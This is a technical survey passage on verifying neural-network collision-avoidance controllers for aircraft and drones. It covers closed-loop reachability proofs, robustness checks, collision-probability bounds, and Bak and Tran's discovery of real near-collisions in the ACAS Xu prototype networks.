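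### How much variation the proof can tolerate

The proof for VerticalCAS still holds if the pilot's acceleration varies by 5 feet per second squared in either direction, but not if it varies by 6. Increasing the variation from 5 to 6 reduced the proved vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost from 101 feet, just above the 100-foot limit, to 12 feet.

With a variation of 5, the assumed accelerations include the full ranges used to design the climb and descent advisories. For "clear of conflict", the design lets the pilot accelerate at up to 10.7 feet per second squared in either direction, but the proof covers only accelerations up to 8. The proof also covers only intruders in level flight.

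The researchers had to change the system to fix the repeated reversals that occurred when pilots responded late. They added a rule that keeps the previous advisory whenever the system would reverse for a second time, and the analysis no longer reached a collision. A relaxed requirement can include the same rule if the set of advisories it allows depends on the number of reversals so far.

HorizontalCAS, their system of turn advisories, was harder to verify. A single pair of speeds required 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor-hours. With exact turn rates the analysis proved a separation of 1,046 feet, but with slight variation a collision became reachable. The researchers then lowered the penalty for alerts in the reference policy and retrained the networks. The new networks acted earlier, which gave the system more room for error, and the proof succeeded with turn rates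 varying by 0.2 degrees per second. The drawback was that they also alerted more often.

Decision boundaries can prevent a safety proof when sensor error is included. To allow for position errors of up to 5% of the distance, the researchers enlarged each cell before listing its advisories. Many cells then contained both "strong left" and "strong right", whatever the previous advisory. The analysis could keep alternating between the two until it reached a collision, so the researchers could not prove safety. They suggested penalising reversals more heavily or applying the rule against repeated reversals here too.

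### A system that fails one check and passes another

*Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian and colleagues, 2020) compared single-decision and closed-loop checks on the same system, an early prototype of ACAS sXu for small drones. The prototype had 50 networks, each with five hidden layers of 30 units, and they gave the same advisory as the table in 94.4% of states.

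The single-decision check left out decision boundaries. The researchers grouped neighbouring table points with the same advisory into boxes and required the network to give that advisory throughout each box. Each box ends at its outermost points, so if one point has "weak left" and the next has "clear of conflict", the strip between them belongs to neither box, and the network may switch advisories anywhere in it. The method also left out some regions away from the boundaries, which the researchers planned to add later.

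The check covered 36,375 boxes, about 1% of the total for 45 networks. It excluded five other networks whose training data contained only "clear of conflict". If the verifier Marabou found a wrong advisory in a box, the program split the box and checked the pieces, down to pieces 5% as wide as the full range of each input. The robust volume is the share of the volume that passed.

The networks had a median robust volume of 99.66% and a mean of 97.68%. Forty-one networks were above 95% and three more were above 80%, but one reached only 67.03%. These figures may understate how often the networks were right, because a piece of the smallest size counted as a failure even if only one point in it was wrong. Still, the researchers found wrong advisories in every network, even after leaving out the boundary strips.

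In the closed-loop check, the own aircraft flew at 186 feet per second and turned at exact rates, while the intruder flew straight at 142 feet per second. A grid of 6.86 million cells was inconclusive. With a finer grid of 34.6 million cells, the analysis proved that the aircraft are at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they lose vertical separation, so the coarse grid had raised a false alarm.

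The same analysis of the original table proved a separation of only 781 feet, so replacing the table with the network did not weaken the guarantee the researchers could prove in this case. The network may not actually keep the aircraft farther apart than the table does, because both figures are lower bounds.

The researchers then allowed both aircraft's turn rates to vary, and also tried encounters that begin with the aircraft already at the same altitude. A proof requires at least 500 feet:

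| Start of the encounter | Variation in turn rate (degrees per second) | Network (feet) | Table (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart horizontally or vertically | 0 | 1,000 | 781 |
| Far apart horizontally or vertically | 0.1 | 819 | 410 |
| Far apart horizontally or vertically | 0.2 | 475 | 280 |
| Same altitude, far apart horizontally | 0.2 | 2,438 | 1,778 |
| Same altitude, far apart horizontally | 0.3 | 993 | 541 |
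| Same altitude, far apart horizontally | 0.5 | 820 | 460 |

From the main starting set, the analysis could not prove either controller safe with a variation of 0.2 degrees per second. When the intruder started at the same altitude, the analysis proved both controllers safe at 0.2 and the network safe at 0.5. An intruder that starts above or below may already be close horizontally, which makes the analysis harder.

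Irfan and colleagues conclude that networks can fail the single-decision check in places and still be safe in the closed loop. Their closed-loop proof supports this for only one pair of speeds. The single-decision check covered the full range, so the worst errors may occur at speeds the proof doesn't cover. The turn rates are also a concern, because the paper defines a strong turn as 3.0 degrees per second but the closed-loop model uses 3.5, and a variation of 0.1 does not cover the difference.

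### Why discrete actions magnify errors

Closed-loop analysis is especially difficult for networks that choose from a list of actions. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) states that such networks tend to amplify the approximation errors of reachability analysis, which calculates every state a system can reach. The paper doesn't measure the effect.

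Suppose the relative altitude is below 2.9 feet in every real encounter, and the network switches from "climb" to "descend" at 3 feet. If the analysis overestimates the limit as 3.1 feet, it has to include "descend", which the network never issues in a real encounter. At the accelerations assumed for VerticalCAS, the own aircraft's altitude after one second differs by 12 feet between the two advisories, and its climb rate differs by 24 feet per second. An error of 0.2 feet has grown to 12 feet after a single decision. If the controller's output changed gradually with altitude, the extra 0.2 feet would usually change the acceleration only slightly.

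The number of cases also grows. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) follows boxes of states forwards in time and splits each box into one copy for every advisory that the network might give. ACAS Xu has five advisories, so 20 decisions could produce 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) boxes. To prevent this, whenever there are more than five boxes, the program merges the two closest boxes with the same advisory into the smallest box that contains both. Merging saves time but adds states that neither box contained, and these may cross another decision boundary.

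Clavière and colleagues applied this to the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft at the same altitude, with fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second and an intruder that flies straight. They divided the starting states into 198,764 boxes and split the difficult ones up to two more times. After 12 days, the program had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. For intruders approaching diagonally from the front left or front right, the figure was about 75%.

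Loose approximation probably accounts for some of the missing 25%. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues used star sets, which, unlike boxes, keep track of linear relations between variables. They proved safety in ten scenarios with the aircraft at the same altitude, including seven in which the intruder comes from the side. The scenarios cover only a sample of the state space.

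Chang and colleagues propose converting the network into a decision tree that gives exactly the same action for every input, which leaves the solver with fewer variables. In two standard control problems, this made verification up to 21 times faster for a car climbing a hill and up to twice as fast for a pole balanced on a cart. The tree has the same boundaries between actions as the network, so an analysis that strays across one still has to follow both actions.

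Clavière and colleagues also criticise Julian and Kochenderfer's method because it checks the aircraft's positions only once per second. Property 3 of the induction requires safety between decisions as well. A large enough margin at each decision can ensure this. At the speeds used for HorizontalCAS, the distance between the aircraft can shrink by at most 385 feet per second. If they are at least 1,046 feet apart at two successive decisions, they remain at least 853 feet apart in between.

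### Bounding the probability of a collision

An analysis that treats every possible response alike reports a collision even if it would take an extremely unlikely series of accelerations. Katz and colleagues (led by Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex) instead calculate an upper limit on the probability of a collision. They give each possible acceleration a probability and apply this rule to every cell c, with P = 1 for collision cells:

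P(c) = max over a of Σ pᵢ × max P(c′).

Here a ranges over the advisories possible in the cell, pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and c′ ranges over the cells that this outcome can reach. Each maximum introduces a source of error:

- **Policy error** comes from assuming the worst advisory in a cell. If the network climbs in almost all of a cell, with a collision probability of 0.01, but descends in one corner, with a probability of 0.20, the whole cell gets 0.20.
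- **Transition error** comes from assuming the worst next cell. If an outcome can lead to cells with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.13, the method uses 0.13 for all of it.

The researchers reduced policy error by using small cells along the network's decision boundaries. They reduced transition error by splitting cells whose possible next cells had very different probabilities. In a test with an intruder descending at 90 feet per second, they obtained these limits for encounters with 40 seconds left:

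| Refinement | Cells | Upper limit on collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Small cells at decision boundaries | 340,000 | 1.0 |
| Also split where next cells differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 0.372 |
| Also split where next cells differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 0.0305 |
| Also split where advisories differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 0.0268 |

With small cells along the boundaries, the limit was still 1.0, which guarantees nothing. Most of the improvement came from reducing transition error. The last step, which targeted policy error again, took four times as long and lowered the limit only slightly, possibly because the boundary cells were already small.

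For the full VerticalCAS system, the calculation took about ten days and gave a limit of 0.0605 for the worst starting cell, in which both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below. In the harsh pilot model used, the pilot follows the previous advisory instead of the current one, and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time after any advisory except "clear of conflict".

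A limit of 6% for the worst encounter is still far from what certification would require. Clavière and colleagues cite, as an example, an aviation requirement that the probability of a catastrophic failure be below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The figures are not directly comparable, because most flight hours contain no such encounter. To compare them, an engineer would need to know how often aircraft meet in each starting state.

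The same calculation can test a relaxed requirement. If *a* ranges over every action that the requirement allows in the cell, the result is an upper bound on the collision probability for any network that meets the requirement.

### Real collisions in the ACAS Xu loop

All of these methods can prove safety, but when a proof fails, the engineer does not know whether the danger is real. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the original 45 ACAS Xu networks safe but found collisions.

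Their assumptions favoured the system:

- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The own aircraft also keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory immediately, turning at exactly 1.5 or 3.0 degrees per second.
- "Clear of conflict" means flying straight.
- The sensors are perfect.
- Every encounter starts beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet.

The method replaces the closed loop with a quantised version, which rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and the program can run it on each one without calculating bounds. The search starts from the collisions and goes backwards:

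1. Divide all collision states into small sets.
2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which the quantised system would have given the advisory that leads to this collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain or the search reaches a valid starting state.
5. If it reaches a starting state, simulate the encounter from there with the original network and no rounding.
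6. If the original system avoids the collision, halve one of the grid spacings and search again.

Steps 5 and 6 separate false counterexamples from real ones, because a collision that exists only because of rounding does not occur in the replay. The first search used a coarse grid, with positions rounded to 500 feet and 1,267,200 sets of collision states. It usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute.

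In one of these encounters, the aircraft are at the same altitude and 61,462 feet apart. The own aircraft flies at 114 feet per second, and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. If the own aircraft flew straight on, the intruder would miss it by more than 4,000 feet. But when the aircraft are 54,540 feet apart, the network advises a weak right turn. It repeats this advisory 47 times in a row and then alternates between strong and weak right turns. After 54 seconds, the own aircraft has turned almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and the two are 253.5 feet apart. This is below the 500-foot limit, so the system has caused a near midair collision.

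No single decision in this encounter looks alarming. At the first turn, the intruder is about ten miles away and the advisory is mild, so an expert shown only that input might reasonably call the turn harmless. The danger becomes clear only over the following minute. Guy Katz and colleagues had accepted the violations of property φ₂ because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, but here the repeated advisory brings the aircraft together.

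In another collision, the intruder flies at 390 feet per second, and the advisory changes abruptly from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before impact. Bak and Tran think the likely cause of the change is a jump in the intruder's bearing from −180 to 180 degrees as it passes directly behind the own aircraft. The two values describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. A tolerance that measures distance by the raw input would therefore treat the two states as far apart, although the aircraft's relative position has hardly changed.

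The collisions vary in severity. In one with a fast own aircraft, the final distance is 498.5 feet, only 1.5 feet inside the limit. The paper doesn't replay the encounters with the original table, so some of the faults may come from the reference policy. It shows that networks which pass many single-decision checks can steer an aircraft into a collision even under ideal conditions, but it doesn't show that small boundary errors caused most of the collisions.

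These collisions do not contradict the closed-loop proofs, which cover other speeds and in some cases other networks. Bak and Tran proved the quantised ACAS Xu system safe with the speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, the values used for HorizontalCAS. The proof took 60.6 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors. They also proved the system safe for all speeds of the own aircraft from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but found a collision in the original system when that speed was between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

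Rounding the inputs can change the advisory near a decision boundary, so a proof about the quantised system may not hold for the original. If the aircraft's software rounds the inputs in the same way, the proof applies directly, except to what happens between the once-per-second checks.

Random testing would probably have missed many of the failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. With the aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, there was about one collision in every 20 million encounters, and none involved an own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision with the own aircraft flying at 964 feet per second.
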